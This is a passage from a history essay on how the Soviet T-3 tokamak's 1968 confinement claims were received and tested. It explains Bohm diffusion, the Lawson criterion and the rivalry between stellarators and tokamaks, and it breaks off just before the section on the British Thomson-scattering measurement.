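# The Soviet T-3 tokamak result of 1968–69 and how fusion research settled on one design

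## Magnetic fusion and its competing machines, 1951 to 1965

T-3 was a tokamak, a Soviet type of experimental machine that held extremely hot gas inside a ring-shaped magnetic field, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. In 1968 the T-3 team reported that its gas was far hotter, and stayed hot for longer, than the gas in rival machines abroad. In 1969 a British team from the Culham laboratory took its own laser to Moscow and confirmed the temperature, and within a few years most laboratories working on magnetic fusion were building tokamaks. For nearly two decades before the T-3 result, nobody knew which kind of machine would work. American, Soviet and British physicists had each started with their own favourite, and at the end of the 1950s the most widely admired was the stellarator, from Princeton.

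### What a fusion plasma needs

Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to bring about is between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it produces a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and a neutron. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. The usual way to get enough fast collisions is to heat the fuel. At temperatures far below those needed for fusion, the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas in which electrons and nuclei (ions) move separately. Physicists measure plasma temperature in electronvolts (eV) or thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million kelvin.

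Besides the temperature T, two quantities matter. The density n is the number of ions in a cubic metre. The energy confinement time τ is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power it loses, so a plasma with a confinement time of one second would lose most of its heat in about a second if heating stopped. It measures how well the plasma is insulated, not how long the machine runs. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that advocates of particular machines sometimes use the pulse length instead and so overstate their results.

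Wurzel and Hsu also set out the argument that J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, first made in 1955. When deuterium and tritium fuse in a plasma containing equal parts of each, the neutrons escape, but the alpha particles are charged, so they stay in the magnetic field and heat the plasma. Each cubic metre gains heat at a rate n²⟨σv⟩ε/4, where ε is the alpha particle's energy (3.5 million electronvolts) and ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. It loses heat through the X-rays that electrons emit when ions deflect them, at a rate Cn²√T, where C is a constant. The remaining loss is heat leaking out at a rate 3nT/τ, since electrons and ions together store 3nT.

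The gain from alpha particles and the loss to X-rays both grow as n², so density drops out when one compares them. Below about 4.3 keV, or 50 million kelvin, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates more than its alpha particles supply, however dense it is and however well the magnets hold it. Above that temperature the plasma can in principle cover all its losses from its own reactions, a state called ignition. Setting gain equal to loss and rearranging gives the condition:

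nTτ = 3T² / (⟨σv⟩ε/4 − C√T)

The left-hand side is the triple product, the usual single measure of how close a magnetic machine has come to working. It is useful because the right-hand side changes little between roughly 10 and 20 keV, the temperatures reactor designers aim for. In this range the reactivity rises roughly as T², an approximation that Greg Hammett, a Princeton plasma physicist, uses in his slides (Hammett (2013), in *Spitzer's Pioneering Fusion Work and the Search for Improved Confinement*). The T² in the numerator therefore nearly cancels the T² in the denominator. The lowest triple product that gives ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at 14 keV. At that temperature, a plasma with 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, about a quarter of a million times thinner than air, would need a confinement time of two seconds.

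A machine can make up for low density with a longer confinement time, but it cannot make up for low temperature with higher density or longer confinement, because cold nuclei hardly fuse. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) advises readers to examine closely the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

### Why a plain ring leaks, and two ways to twist it

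A magnetic field can hold a plasma because a charged particle does not easily cross it. The particle circles a field line while sliding freely along it. In a field of 5 tesla and at 50 keV, the circles have a radius of about a centimetre for deuterium ions and under a millimetre for electrons, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). The particle can still escape along the line, so the obvious remedy is to bend the tube into a ring so that the lines have no ends.

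A plain ring-shaped magnetic field loses its plasma within moments. The coils are closer together around the hole in the middle than at the outer edge, so the field is weaker on the outside. A circling particle turns slightly wider where the field is weaker, so its circles do not quite close and it drifts vertically. Ions drift one way and electrons the other. If the ions drift down, positive charge collects at the bottom of the tube and negative charge at the top, and the resulting electric field, combined with the magnetic field, pushes both ions and electrons into the outer wall. Hammett notes that this happens before a particle has gone once around the ring. Spitzer (1957) reached the same conclusion by treating the plasma as a fluid in *Theory of Confinement in the Stellarator*, a report for the then-secret American programme. He found that if the field lines are plain circles, the plasma's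 pressure and the magnetic force cannot balance steadily.

Twisting the field lines solves this problem. Each line then winds slowly around the core of the tube as it travels the long way around the ring. An ion that drifts steadily downward spends part of its journey above the core, where the drift carries it toward the core, and part below, where the drift carries it away, so the two effects roughly cancel. Electrons can also move along the twisted lines from top to bottom and neutralise the charge that would otherwise build up.

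The rotational transform is the angle a field line turns about the core in one trip around the ring. At a distance r from the core, in a ring of radius R, it equals 2πR/r times the ratio of the field running the short way around the tube to the field running the long way. Martin Kruskal, the first theorist Spitzer hired, proved that a twisted line followed for many circuits traces out a closed surface almost exactly. A good magnetic ring therefore consists of nested surfaces, with constant plasma pressure on each.

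The tokamak and the stellarator differ in how they twist their magnetic field lines. In a tokamak, coils around the tube make the main field, and a transformer drives a current through the plasma. The current's own magnetic field circles the tube the short way, which twists the lines. The current also heats the plasma through electrical resistance (ohmic heating), so this heating needs no extra equipment. But a transformer drives the current only while its magnetic flux keeps rising, and the flux has an upper limit. Spitzer concluded that the current "must be transient". In a stellarator, external coils produce the entire field, including its twist. The first version bent the tube out of its plane into a figure eight. In the simplest form of this design, a field line turns on each circuit by four times the angle at which the end loops tilt. Later versions kept a flat ring and wound extra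 conductors helically around it. The stellarator can in principle run continuously, and its field comes from fixed coils, whereas a tokamak depends on a current that can move with the plasma. However, the stellarator's coils are much harder to build.

Two other families competed with these. A pinch drives a large current through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes and heats it. A mirror machine is a straight tube with a stronger field at each end, which turns many particles back before they escape. The field's first public embarrassment came in January 1958, when British physicists wrongly announced that their large pinch, ZETA, had reached an ion temperature of 300 eV. Wurzel and Hsu list a temperature of 90 eV and a confinement time of a ten-thousandth of a second for ZETA's 1957 discharges.

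### Bohm diffusion

Even perfect magnetic surfaces leak a little, because colliding particles can move from one field line to the next. This loss is slow and gets slower as the plasma heats up, since fast particles collide less often. Reactor plans of the early 1950s relied on the loss being slow. In his first stellarator paper, of July 1951, Spitzer considered a tube of deuterium and tritium half a metre in radius at 100 million degrees. He calculated that it would produce 37,000 watts of fusion power per centimetre of length and lose about 510 watts to X-rays and 530 to collisions.

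Experiments in the 1940s had already hinted at something much worse. The physicist David Bohm had found that plasma in electric arcs crossed a magnetic field far faster than collisions could explain, and he put the excess down to waves in the plasma. The rule that carries his name gives the rate of spreading, the diffusion coefficient D, in square metres per second:

D = T/(16B)

with the electron temperature T in volts (a plasma at 1 keV counts as 1,000 volts) and the magnetic field B in tesla. The factor of 16 comes from experience and not from a derivation. What frightened people was the T on top. Plasma leaves a tube of radius a in a time of about a²/(6D), so under Bohm's rule the confinement time falls as fast as the temperature rises. The product of the two then stays where it is, and heating the plasma adds nothing to the triple product.

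Bohm diffusion would make a fusion power plant impractical. At 14 keV in a field of 5 tesla, the diffusion coefficient D is 175 square metres per second, so a plasma one metre in radius would empty in about a thousandth of a second. Ignition at a density of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre needs two seconds of confinement. Closing the gap by size alone would take a tube of plasma about 90 metres thick, and no improvement in fuel or turbines could make such a design workable. As far as anyone knew, the problem affected machines of every shape. Shafranov and colleagues call Bohm diffusion the sword of Damocles of fusion research because it "seemed universal".

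Spitzer saw early that oscillations could be a danger. Eight days after his first paper, he finished a second one about them, which cited Bohm's work. With so many particles and so few collisions, he wrote, "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising" (quoted in Stix, 1998, *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*). The calculations for the machines nevertheless assumed a quiet plasma, the only kind theorists then knew how to treat.

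### Spitzer considers a tokamak and drops it

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, a physicist working for him, had achieved a controlled release of atomic energy. Richter's work turned out to be worthless, but the announcement led Lyman Spitzer, chair of Princeton's astronomy department, to take up fusion. He heard the news as he was leaving for a ski trip to Aspen, and on the chair lift he thought about how controlled fusion might be achieved. *The Evolution of Stellarator Theory at Princeton* (Johnson 2001) reports that he settled on a plasma at 100 million kelvin, with 10²¹ particles per cubic metre and a confinement time of one second. These values give a triple product of nearly 9 × 10²¹ keV s m⁻³, about three times the minimum for ignition, so he had correctly estimated the scale of the problem before he had any apparatus. On 11 May he described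 a figure-eight stellarator to the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington, and funding began on 1 July.

Hammett repeats, as a story, the claim that Spitzer invented the tokamak on the same chair lift. The written evidence is a little later and quite solid. In a paper of 28 January 1952, Spitzer proved that no plain ring can hold a plasma, then considered a "Type C system", in which external coils make a field around a ring and an induced current along the field lines makes them spiral. This is a tokamak. Stix, who quotes the passage, remarks that Spitzer invented the tokamak and discarded it in this one paragraph. Spitzer had two practical objections. The current "cannot be sustained in a steady equilibrium", and starting it up quickly would probably set off oscillations in the plasma.

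The first objection was correct, and Spitzer repeated it in his 1957 report. It counts against a tokamak as a power station, but has almost no force against an experiment lasting some thousandths of a second. Spitzer was thinking about power stations from the start. He had planned a sequence of four machines, Models A to D, the last of which was to be a full-size plant for industry to build. The second objection was a reasonable guess given what Bohm had seen. But Princeton soon began heating its stellarators by driving currents through the plasma, which carried much the same risk.

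Princeton even built something close to the rejected device in 1956, when Thomas Stix and Richard Palladino took apart a modular stellarator called B-64 and reassembled it as a flat racetrack. Its external field had no twist, and they ran it with strong ohmic heating. They reported ion temperatures above 100 eV, a good figure for the time. Stix later called it America's first tokamak, but nobody seems to have thought so then, and the laboratory went on with stellarators.

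### Moscow keeps T-3

The Soviet programme also arrived at a ring-shaped design, but from a different starting point. In July 1950 Oleg Lavrent'ev, a Red Army sergeant on Sakhalin Island, wrote to the Central Committee proposing to hold deuterium between electrically charged grids. Andrei Sakharov, who reviewed the letter, doubted that any grid would survive and began to consider a magnetic field instead. Within three months he and Igor Tamm, both busy with the hydrogen bomb, had worked out the first estimates for a magnetic reactor. To stop the vertical drift, Sakharov first proposed hanging a current-carrying ring inside the plasma, and later proposed inducing the current in the plasma itself. Perón's announcement also hurried the Soviet officials who had been delaying the plan, and Stalin signed the resolution on 5 May 1951.

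At first, most of the Kurchatov Institute's experimenters built pinches without any strong external field, because theory predicted that if a current alone could squeeze the plasma, the temperature would grow as the square of the current. In July 1952 one group detected neutrons, the expected sign of fusion, but checks and further work showed that an instability kept the plasma from heating as the current rose. Only a small group under Igor Golovin and Natan Yavlinsky kept working on Sakharov and Tamm's idea, which became the tokamak, and for years it made little progress, with temperatures stuck at 10 to 30 eV. The first tokamak-like machine, in 1955, had a ceramic chamber, and silicon lines in the plasma's light showed that the wall was evaporating into it. A machine now known as T-1 followed in late 1957, with a stainless steel liner inside a copper vessel. *Which was the first "tokamak"—or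 was it "tokomag"?*, a short history from ITER, the international tokamak project in France, includes the recollections of Vladimir Mukhovatov, who had joined the group as a student. He remembered that Lev Artsimovich, the head of the plasma department and later the tokamak's champion, used to compare fusion in a tokamak to making a cigarette out of cigarette smoke.

In 1958 the governments concerned declassified their fusion work for a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the rival programmes saw each other's machines properly for the first time. Artsimovich called it "a fair of ideas". By the account of Shafranov and colleagues, the star was Spitzer's stellarator, because it could run continuously, which is what one wants from a power source. (The Soviet delegation had a stellarator on show as well. The American theorist Marshall Rosenbluth, in an interview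 that Hammett quotes, said a Soviet colleague later admitted to him that it was a fake, put in so that the Americans could not claim an idea the Soviets lacked.)

Igor Kurchatov, the head of the institute, was impressed enough to push Yavlinsky to stop building his new, larger tokamak, T-3, and turn to stellarators. Yavlinsky asked two young theorists, Stanislav Braginskii and Vitaly Shafranov, to compare the designs, and they gave two arguments for the tokamak. For the same chamber length, a tokamak has a wider tube, so the walls disturb the plasma less. A tokamak also carries more current, which was an advantage because nobody yet had any other way to heat a plasma.

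Shafranov wrote this down more than forty years later and says the arguments went "roughly" like this, so not much should rest on the exact wording. As he reports it, the two theorists made a modest case. They argued only that a tokamak was the better experiment to do next with the tools at hand. They did not claim that it would escape Bohm diffusion, which was the most important question, or answer Spitzer's point about steady running. Kurchatov apparently did not insist, and T-3 went ahead.

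### Model C and Bohm's law

Princeton meanwhile put its hopes in Model C, which Spitzer had planned as a quarter-scale prototype of the full power plant. At a closed meeting in February 1955, the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that a plasma inside a magnetic field can escape by trading places with the field around it, and he compared confining one to holding jello with rubber bands. Spitzer then cancelled Model C. Over the next few years, Princeton's theorists found that helical windings could make the field's twist differ from one magnetic surface to the next, so that neighbouring field lines are no longer parallel and cannot easily swap places. Work on Model C resumed. The theorists expected confinement to improve as the square of the tube's radius, so a bigger machine seemed the best next step.

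The smaller machines had already confined plasma poorly. In Model B-3, which ran from 1958 with a tube five centimetres across, plasma escaped about three times as fast as Bohm's formula predicts over a wide range of conditions, and confinement never lasted more than a few tens of microseconds. The helical windings made no visible difference. Some researchers blamed the tube's small size, which was still a plausible explanation.

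That excuse did not apply to Model C. Stix gives its starting date as 1961, while Fusion Energy Base's *Model C* gives March 1962. The machine was a racetrack 12 metres around, holding a plasma 5 to 7.5 centimetres in radius in a field of typically 3.5 tesla. Helical windings on the bends could turn the field lines by up to about 180 degrees per circuit. Stix reports that, across a broad range of experiments, the confinement time rose in proportion to the magnetic field and fell in proportion to the electron temperature, as Bohm's law predicts. The law also roughly predicts the length of the confinement time. At 200 eV and 3.5 tesla it gives 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds for plasmas of that radius, and Wurzel and Hsu list 0.1 milliseconds for Model C in 1969, though their figure is for heat and Bohm's law is about particles. They give the machine's triple product as 1.0 × 10¹⁴, about one thirty-millionth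 of the value needed for ignition.

Princeton's physicists suspected for a while that the plasma losses came from a fault in their own machine, the Model C stellarator. Small errors in the field can break up the magnetic surfaces into separate pockets, known as magnetic islands, through which plasma escapes. The physicists sent an electron beam many times around the empty machine and found sizeable islands only when they distorted the field on purpose. The islands present in normal running were too small to explain the losses. Radio-frequency heating was more successful and by 1969 had brought the ions to an average of 400 eV, but heating the ions did not reduce the losses. Princeton ran the machine as a stellarator until the end of the decade, then rebuilt it as a tokamak.

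By the early 1960s, then, it was reasonable to believe Bohm's law. Every stellarator that Princeton ran carefully had lost plasma at the Bohm rate or faster, and the best evidence against the law came from mirror machines, which were not ring-shaped. In 1961 the Soviet experimenter Mikhail Ioffe reported that he had stabilised the plasma in a mirror machine by reshaping the field so that it grew stronger in every direction away from the centre. Shafranov and colleagues recall that the theorist Boris Kadomtsev's explanation of the result convinced them that Bohm diffusion was absent there. When Spitzer and Frieman reviewed the 1965 fusion conference for other physicists, Spitzer picked out this kind of stabilisation as the major milestone. The Soviet team had claimed at the same meeting that its tokamaks also beat Bohm's limit, but Spitzer was not persuaded. As late as December 1967, Ohkawa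 and Rostoker (1967), in *Plasma confinement in the toroidal multipole*, wrote that most of the world's effort had gone into stellarators. They named Model C and the "Tokomak" in Moscow as examples of the largest, apparently seeing no need to distinguish the two kinds of machine.

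## The Soviet claims of 1965 and 1968 and why they were doubted

Yavlinsky died in a plane crash in the summer of 1962, before T-3 was started, and Artsimovich gave the job of starting it to a younger physicist, Strelkov. T-3 was then the largest tokamak in existence. Woods (2006), in *The quest for fusion power*, describes a ring with a radius of 1 metre, holding a plasma 15 centimetres in radius that carried a current of 100,000 to 250,000 amperes. The plasma was two to three times as wide as Model C's, in a ring half as long.

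Woods gives the main field as 1.5 tesla, but it must have been stronger when the current peaked. If a tokamak's field lines turn more than once around the core on each trip around the ring, the plasma column bends into a corkscrew and hits the wall. At 1.5 tesla, a current of 250,000 amperes would turn them about one and a half times. T-3's coils could supply up to 3.5 tesla. At 2.5 tesla and 100,000 amperes, the lines turn about 130 degrees per trip, well inside the limit. Woods attributes the tokamak's advantage over similar Western machines to this strong field along the tube.

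### Two temperatures for one plasma

A solid thermometer would ruin a plasma at millions of degrees, so the Kurchatov group inferred T-3's temperature from electrical and magnetic measurements. For years it had relied on conductivity. Electrons carry the current, and collisions with ions slow them down. Faster electrons are harder to deflect, so a plasma's conductivity increases with temperature, in proportion to T^(3/2). The group measured the current and the voltage around the ring, calculated the conductivity, and converted it to a temperature with Spitzer's standard formula.

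Impurities make this method underestimate the temperature. An oxygen or metal ion from the wall carries several units of charge and deflects electrons much more strongly than a hydrogen nucleus does, so a contaminated plasma conducts less well than a pure one at the same temperature. Woods cites a survey of 11 early tokamaks, many of them heavily contaminated, with an average effective ion charge of about 5, compared with 1 for pure hydrogen. Conductivity is roughly inversely proportional to this charge, so assuming pure hydrogen would underestimate the temperature of such a plasma by a factor of 5^(2/3), or nearly 3.

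Artsimovich proposed a method that does not depend on collisions, the diamagnetic measurement. A charged particle circling a field line acts as a tiny loop of current whose own field opposes the main one, so a hot, dense plasma weakens the field around it. The current driven through the plasma has the opposite effect and strengthens the main field slightly. A wire loop around the tube registers the net change in magnetic flux, ΔΦ, which is positive when the plasma strengthens the field. The average pressure is then

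⟨p⟩ = μ₀I²/(8π²a²) − BΔΦ/(πa²μ₀)

where I is the plasma current, a the plasma's radius, B the main field and μ₀ the magnetic constant. Pressure is density times the sum of the electron and ion temperatures. With a separate measurement of density and an allowance for the ions, it gives the electron temperature.

If T-3 held 2 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre at 500 eV and as many ions at 200 eV, their pressure would lower a magnetic field of 2.5 tesla by only about one part in two thousand. Noise from the flywheel generator that powered the coils hid this change, and the group took almost two years to filter out the noise. The first reliable readings came just before the 1965 fusion conference and gave an average electron temperature of 400 to 600 eV, three to four times the value calculated from the plasma's conductivity.

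Artsimovich, Bobrovskii and Mirnov (1967), in *Thermal insulation of plasma in the "Tokamaks"*, reported a "significant difference" between the electron temperatures derived from diamagnetic and conductivity measurements. The paper also claimed that, for most of the discharge, two tokamaks of very different sizes held their heat for much longer than Bohm's formula allows. Impurities from the walls could explain a temperature difference of this size, and in that case the diamagnetic value was the right one. But waves in a turbulent plasma also scatter electrons and reduce conductivity, and most people thought turbulence explained Bohm's law.

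The claim about Bohm's formula depended heavily on which temperature was correct. The group knew the heating power directly from the current and voltage, so the energy confinement time they calculated was proportional to the temperature they assumed. The Bohm time is inversely proportional to temperature, so the ratio of the two varies as the square of the temperature. If the conductivity value was right and the plasma was three times colder than the diamagnetic signal implied, a confinement time that seemed ten times the Bohm time was only about equal to it.

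### Culham, 1965

According to Europhysics News (1974), a suspicion had grown by the mid-1960s that no magnetic field would ever hold a plasma well. In September 1965, two hundred physicists met at Culham for the International Atomic Energy Agency's second fusion conference. Artsimovich told them that confinement in the Soviet machines was "almost 10 times the Bohm limit". Spitzer, who summed up the experimental papers, replied that such a factor did not yet prove that Bohm diffusion was absent. This description of the exchange comes from Shafranov and colleagues, who were on the Soviet side, but Spitzer's account agrees.

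In Spitzer and Frieman, in *Report from Culham*, Spitzer put the largest tokamak's losses at about a tenth of the Bohm rate. He accepted that the tokamak group had corrected for a common error, in which escaping plasma turns to gas at the wall, drifts back and makes the losses look smaller. But he thought the exact rate mattered less than how widely the losses appeared. Model C lost plasma at the Bohm rate whether Princeton heated it with a current, with radio waves, with microwaves or not at all. (A group at Garching in West Germany had found a cool caesium plasma leaking at only a tenth of the Bohm rate. He called this result "more hopeful" and did not try to explain it.)

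Spitzer's objection was sound because the 16 in Bohm's formula was only empirical. A machine that lost plasma ten times more slowly could still follow Bohm's law, with losses that rose as the plasma got hotter. To refute the law, the Soviet group had to show that confinement did not worsen with temperature, which a single favourable ratio could not do. Over the next three years the group studied how confinement changed with temperature. At the next conference Artsimovich presented an empirical rule in which the energy confinement time grows with the area of the plasma's cross-section, the magnetic field of its current and, more weakly, its density. Smirnov (2009), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, calls the finding that heat insulation did not worsen with temperature the basic result of those years. This finding addressed Spitzer's objection, but the temperatures behind it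 still came from the magnetic measurements that outsiders doubted.

### What the mirror machines had shown

Mirror machines, at least, were already losing plasma more slowly than Bohm's law predicted. Ioffe's reshaped field, weakest at the centre, had raised the density of the trapped plasma by orders of magnitude. By the Culham meeting, six devices in the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States had tested such a field. Spitzer reported that density or confinement time improved in all six, by a factor of about five on average. The remaining losses in three of them seemed to come from collisions or from ions picking up electrons from stray gas. He attributed those in the other three to instabilities that arise when particle speeds depart from the normal thermal spread.

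Ioffe's result was accepted because other laboratories could reproduce it with plasmas made in different ways. It did not carry over to ring-shaped devices, because their magnetic field cannot have a true minimum. Designers could only make the field increase outward on average along each field line, and nobody yet knew whether that was enough to keep the plasma stable.

Soviet theorists had a reason to think a tokamak might succeed where a stellarator had failed. Kadomtsev (1967), in *Plasma Instability and Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*, a lecture from the previous November, started from the fact that electrons move very freely along field lines. If each line stays on a closed surface inside the plasma, the electrons spread out over that surface and settle into balance with the electric field, so slow waves can hardly push them across it. If the lines wander out of the plasma, the electrons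 follow them to the wall, causing losses of Bohm's size. Kadomtsev argued that a tokamak tends to restore its magnetic surfaces after a disturbance because it is the same all the way around the ring. The more complicated field of a stellarator needed further study.

He thought it "quite realistic" to cut losses to a hundredth of the Bohm rate. For a reactor at 10 keV in a field of 10 tesla, with a plasma pressure one hundredth of the magnetic pressure, this would reduce the plasma's radius from 14 metres to 1.4. His theory did not depend on T-3's temperature, so it gave Soviet physicists another reason to believe the measurements. But theorists had been promising quiet plasmas since 1951, so a physicist at Princeton could reasonably doubt this prediction too.

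### Novosibirsk, August 1968

The third conference met in the first week of August 1968 at Akademgorodok, the science town outside Novosibirsk. Artsimovich announced there that T-3 and a smaller tokamak, TM-3, had reached electron temperatures above 10 million degrees, or nearly 1 keV, and held them for 10 to 20 milliseconds. In ITER's *August 1968*, Jean Jacquinot, then a young French physicist, remembers the talk as a thunderclap. Valery Chuyanov, who worked on mirror machines at the Kurchatov Institute, says in the same account that "many people just could not believe what they were hearing," and that Artsimovich's group had deliberately reported less than it had measured.

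Another participant, Kadomtsev (1969), however, told Soviet readers in *Third International Conference on Plasma Physics and Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research* that there had been no sensational reports. He listed the tokamak beside an American mirror machine and the theta pinches, in which a rapidly rising magnetic field squeezes a dense plasma for some millionths of a second. His figures for the tokamak were a temperature of 0.3 to 0.5 keV, a density of up to 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre and a lifetime of about 10 milliseconds. He said the conference had not fully solved the problem of holding a plasma in a ring.

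The claims grew in the following months. Artsimovich spent a month in the United States in 1969, and *Physics Today* published two conversations with him that June. *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, by James Tuck, describes his visit to Los Alamos, where Tuck had founded the fusion programme. Gloria Lubkin, an editor at the magazine, contributed an interview from MIT. She wrote that the group had claimed at Novosibirsk to confine plasma 30 times better than Bohm's law predicted, and that Artsimovich was now claiming 100 times. A reactor was thought to need between 100 and 1,000. Artsimovich also argued that the stellarator's poor confinement gave nobody grounds to treat Bohm's law as a law of nature.

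### How far above Bohm T-3 really was

Part of the confusion about T-3 came from the different times quoted for it. Artsimovich reported in *Heating of Ions in "Tokamak" Machines* that the current through the plasma lasted about 50 milliseconds. The 10 to 20 milliseconds in ITER's account is how long the plasma stayed hot. Woods gives the energy confinement time as "only a few milliseconds". These figures are compatible because the current kept heating the plasma while heat leaked out, so the plasma could stay hot for several confinement times. Kadomtsev's lifetime of 10 milliseconds is harder to interpret because he did not say whether he meant the heat, the particles or the discharge.

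Only the energy confinement time belongs in Lawson's condition, but Tuck's table multiplied T-3's density by 20 milliseconds. He concluded that T-3 was five times better on this measure than Scylla IV, Los Alamos's own theta pinch. With 3 milliseconds, a fair reading of Woods's "few", the product drops from 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹¹ seconds per cubic centimetre, slightly below Scylla IV's 2 × 10¹¹. T-3 was still far ahead of Princeton's Model C. With the same 3 milliseconds, Woods's figures of 2 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre and ions at about 0.2 keV give a triple product of about 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³, roughly a hundred times Model C's.

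At 1 keV and 2.5 tesla, Bohm's formula gives a diffusion coefficient D of 1,000/(16 × 2.5), or 25 square metres per second. For a radius a of 0.15 metres, the emptying time a²/(5.8D), using 5.8 instead of the rounded 6, is 0.16 milliseconds. A confinement time of 3 milliseconds is about 19 times longer.

But 1 keV is close to the temperature at the centre, and heat also has to cross the cooler plasma outside it, where Bohm diffusion is slower. Using an average temperature gives a fairer comparison and halves the advantage.

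| Temperature | Main field | Bohm time | 3 ms divided by Bohm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 keV (near the peak) | 2.5 T | 0.16 ms | 19 |
| 0.5 keV (average) | 2.5 T | 0.31 ms | 10 |
| 1 keV (near the peak) | 1.5 T | 0.09 ms | 32 |
| 0.5 keV (average) | 1.5 T | 0.19 ms | 16 |

The factor of 30 announced at Novosibirsk can be reached by using the peak temperature and a weak field in the calculation. A factor of 100 would need a confinement time of roughly 9 to 16 milliseconds at 1 keV, which suggests that the calculation used one of the longer times, or that the best discharges were much better than Woods's figures. A factor of 10 is safer, and it matches both Smirnov's "order of magnitude" and what Artsimovich had said at Culham. That was still a striking result for a ring heated by its own current, provided the temperature inferred from diamagnetic measurements was right.

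### What the sceptics had to say

Smirnov reports that even before Novosibirsk, Spitzer had said that the Soviet methods of measuring temperature could not give reliable results. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The Soviet group acknowledged in its own paper that its two methods disagreed, and the ratio of the confinement time to the Bohm value varies with the square of the temperature. No one could check the result elsewhere, because only the Kurchatov Institute had a tokamak. When Lubkin asked why, Artsimovich called it the *spécialité de maison*. By 1965, six devices in four countries had supported Ioffe's result, while all the evidence for T-3 came from one laboratory.

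The most serious physical objection came from Mel Gottlieb, who directed the Princeton laboratory. Jacquinot remembers him arguing heatedly with Artsimovich at Novosibirsk, insisting that the group had measured runaway electrons. The faster an electron moves, the less collisions slow it. In a tokamak, a voltage pushes electrons around the ring throughout the discharge, so an electron that starts fast enough gains more speed on each circuit than collisions take away, and keeps accelerating. A few such electrons can hold much of a plasma's energy. Suppose that 99 of every 100 electrons have a temperature of 100 eV and the other is at 40 keV. The diamagnetic signal would give the average, about 500 eV, although the plasma that has to do the fusing is at only 100 eV. The conductivity method would give a lower value, as it did on T-3.

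Two facts weakened this objection. Runaway electrons travel mainly along the field, while the diamagnetic signal registers only motion around it. They also carry current. At T-3's density, if one electron in a hundred had an energy of 40 keV and all of these moved the same way around the ring, they would carry about 250,000 amperes, the most that T-3 ever ran. The plasma would then have looked like an excellent conductor, but it looked like a poor one. The objection therefore works only if something scatters the fast electrons in all directions. Waves in the plasma could do that, and most physicists thought a plasma in a ring was full of waves. In 1968 nobody could rule out such scattering from the magnetic signals alone.

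Gottlieb proposed putting a wire into the plasma to remove the runaway electrons and watching the temperature drop. This test would not have settled much. An ordinary electron at 1 keV goes around T-3's ring in a third of a microsecond and would also soon hit the wire, so a plasma that really was hot would have cooled too.

The ion measurements were better evidence. A hot ion that takes an electron from a stray gas atom becomes neutral and escapes the magnetic field, and its speed shows how hot the ions are. At Novosibirsk, the group had reported an ion temperature of 420 eV from this method, which was developed at a Leningrad institute. Some physicists objected that the method overestimated the temperature, which is plausible because a fast atom is more likely than a slow one to escape before losing its electron again. The group then filled the machine with deuterium and counted the neutrons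 from fusion, which gave 5 million degrees, or about 430 eV. Artsimovich's later report on ion heating gives 300 to 400 eV by both methods for as long as the group could measure.

The ion temperature was also evidence about the electrons. The current heats the electrons, which heat the ions by colliding with them. Runaways collide too rarely to do much of this heating, so if the ions were at 400 eV, the bulk of the electrons had to be hotter still. But this argument assumes that only collisions heat the ions. Artsimovich himself reported that collisions could account for the ion heating at higher densities, around 3 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre, but that at lower densities some process connected with instabilities had to be heating the ions as well. A determined sceptic could suppose that the same process was at work at all densities.

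Neutrons had also misled fusion physicists before. ZETA's builders had detected them too when they wrongly announced a temperature of 300 eV in 1958, but most of these neutrons came from ions accelerated by electric fields in the unstable plasma, not from a plasma that was hot throughout. Like T-3, ZETA was a large ring heated by its own current, and its builders had inferred its temperature indirectly. The temperature they announced was close to the one now reported for T-3's ions. When Braginskii and Shafranov tried to work out from newspaper reports what the British had built, they even concluded that it was a kind of tokamak. Physicists who remembered ZETA could reasonably want a direct measurement before believing another such claim. Artsimovich himself had insisted on the checks that ended the Soviet excitement over pinch neutrons in 1952, and at the 1961 conference in Salzburg he had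 challenged Los Alamos's claim that its Scylla machine had produced fusion by heat.

Rejecting the result because it broke Bohm's law was less reasonable than doubting the temperature measurement, though the measurement turned out to be right. Jacquinot remembers Gottlieb saying, "This is not possible!" But Bohm's law was an empirical rule, so T-3 contradicted no theory by beating it. By 1968 mirror machines had already beaten it, the caesium plasma at Garching had leaked far more slowly than it predicts, and Lubkin could write that American multipoles (rings with current-carrying conductors inside the plasma) and even some stellarators had beaten the Bohm time. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) later reported electron temperatures of up to 1 keV, in agreement with the other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible.

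Artsimovich himself was not yet asking other countries to build tokamaks. When Lubkin asked what he would tell the US Atomic Energy Commission, he said he would advise it "to wait one or two years to be absolutely sure of our interpretation". If the interpretation held, he said, American physicists might do the same thing. At Los Alamos he wrote out and signed a list of priorities for American fusion research, which began with the theta pinch and did not include the tokamak.

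## The British laser measurement in Moscow, 1969

In June 1969, when *Physics Today* printed Artsimovich's advice to wait, physicists from Culham were already fitting a laser to T-3. The dispute had narrowed to the temperature of the bulk of the plasma's electrons. The diamagnetic method was reliable only if no small group of very fast electrons held most of the heat, and the conductivity method only if the plasma was clean and quiet. Culham's method, Thomson scattering, did not depend on either condition because it determines the electrons' speeds from the light they scatter.

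### How scattered light gives a temperature

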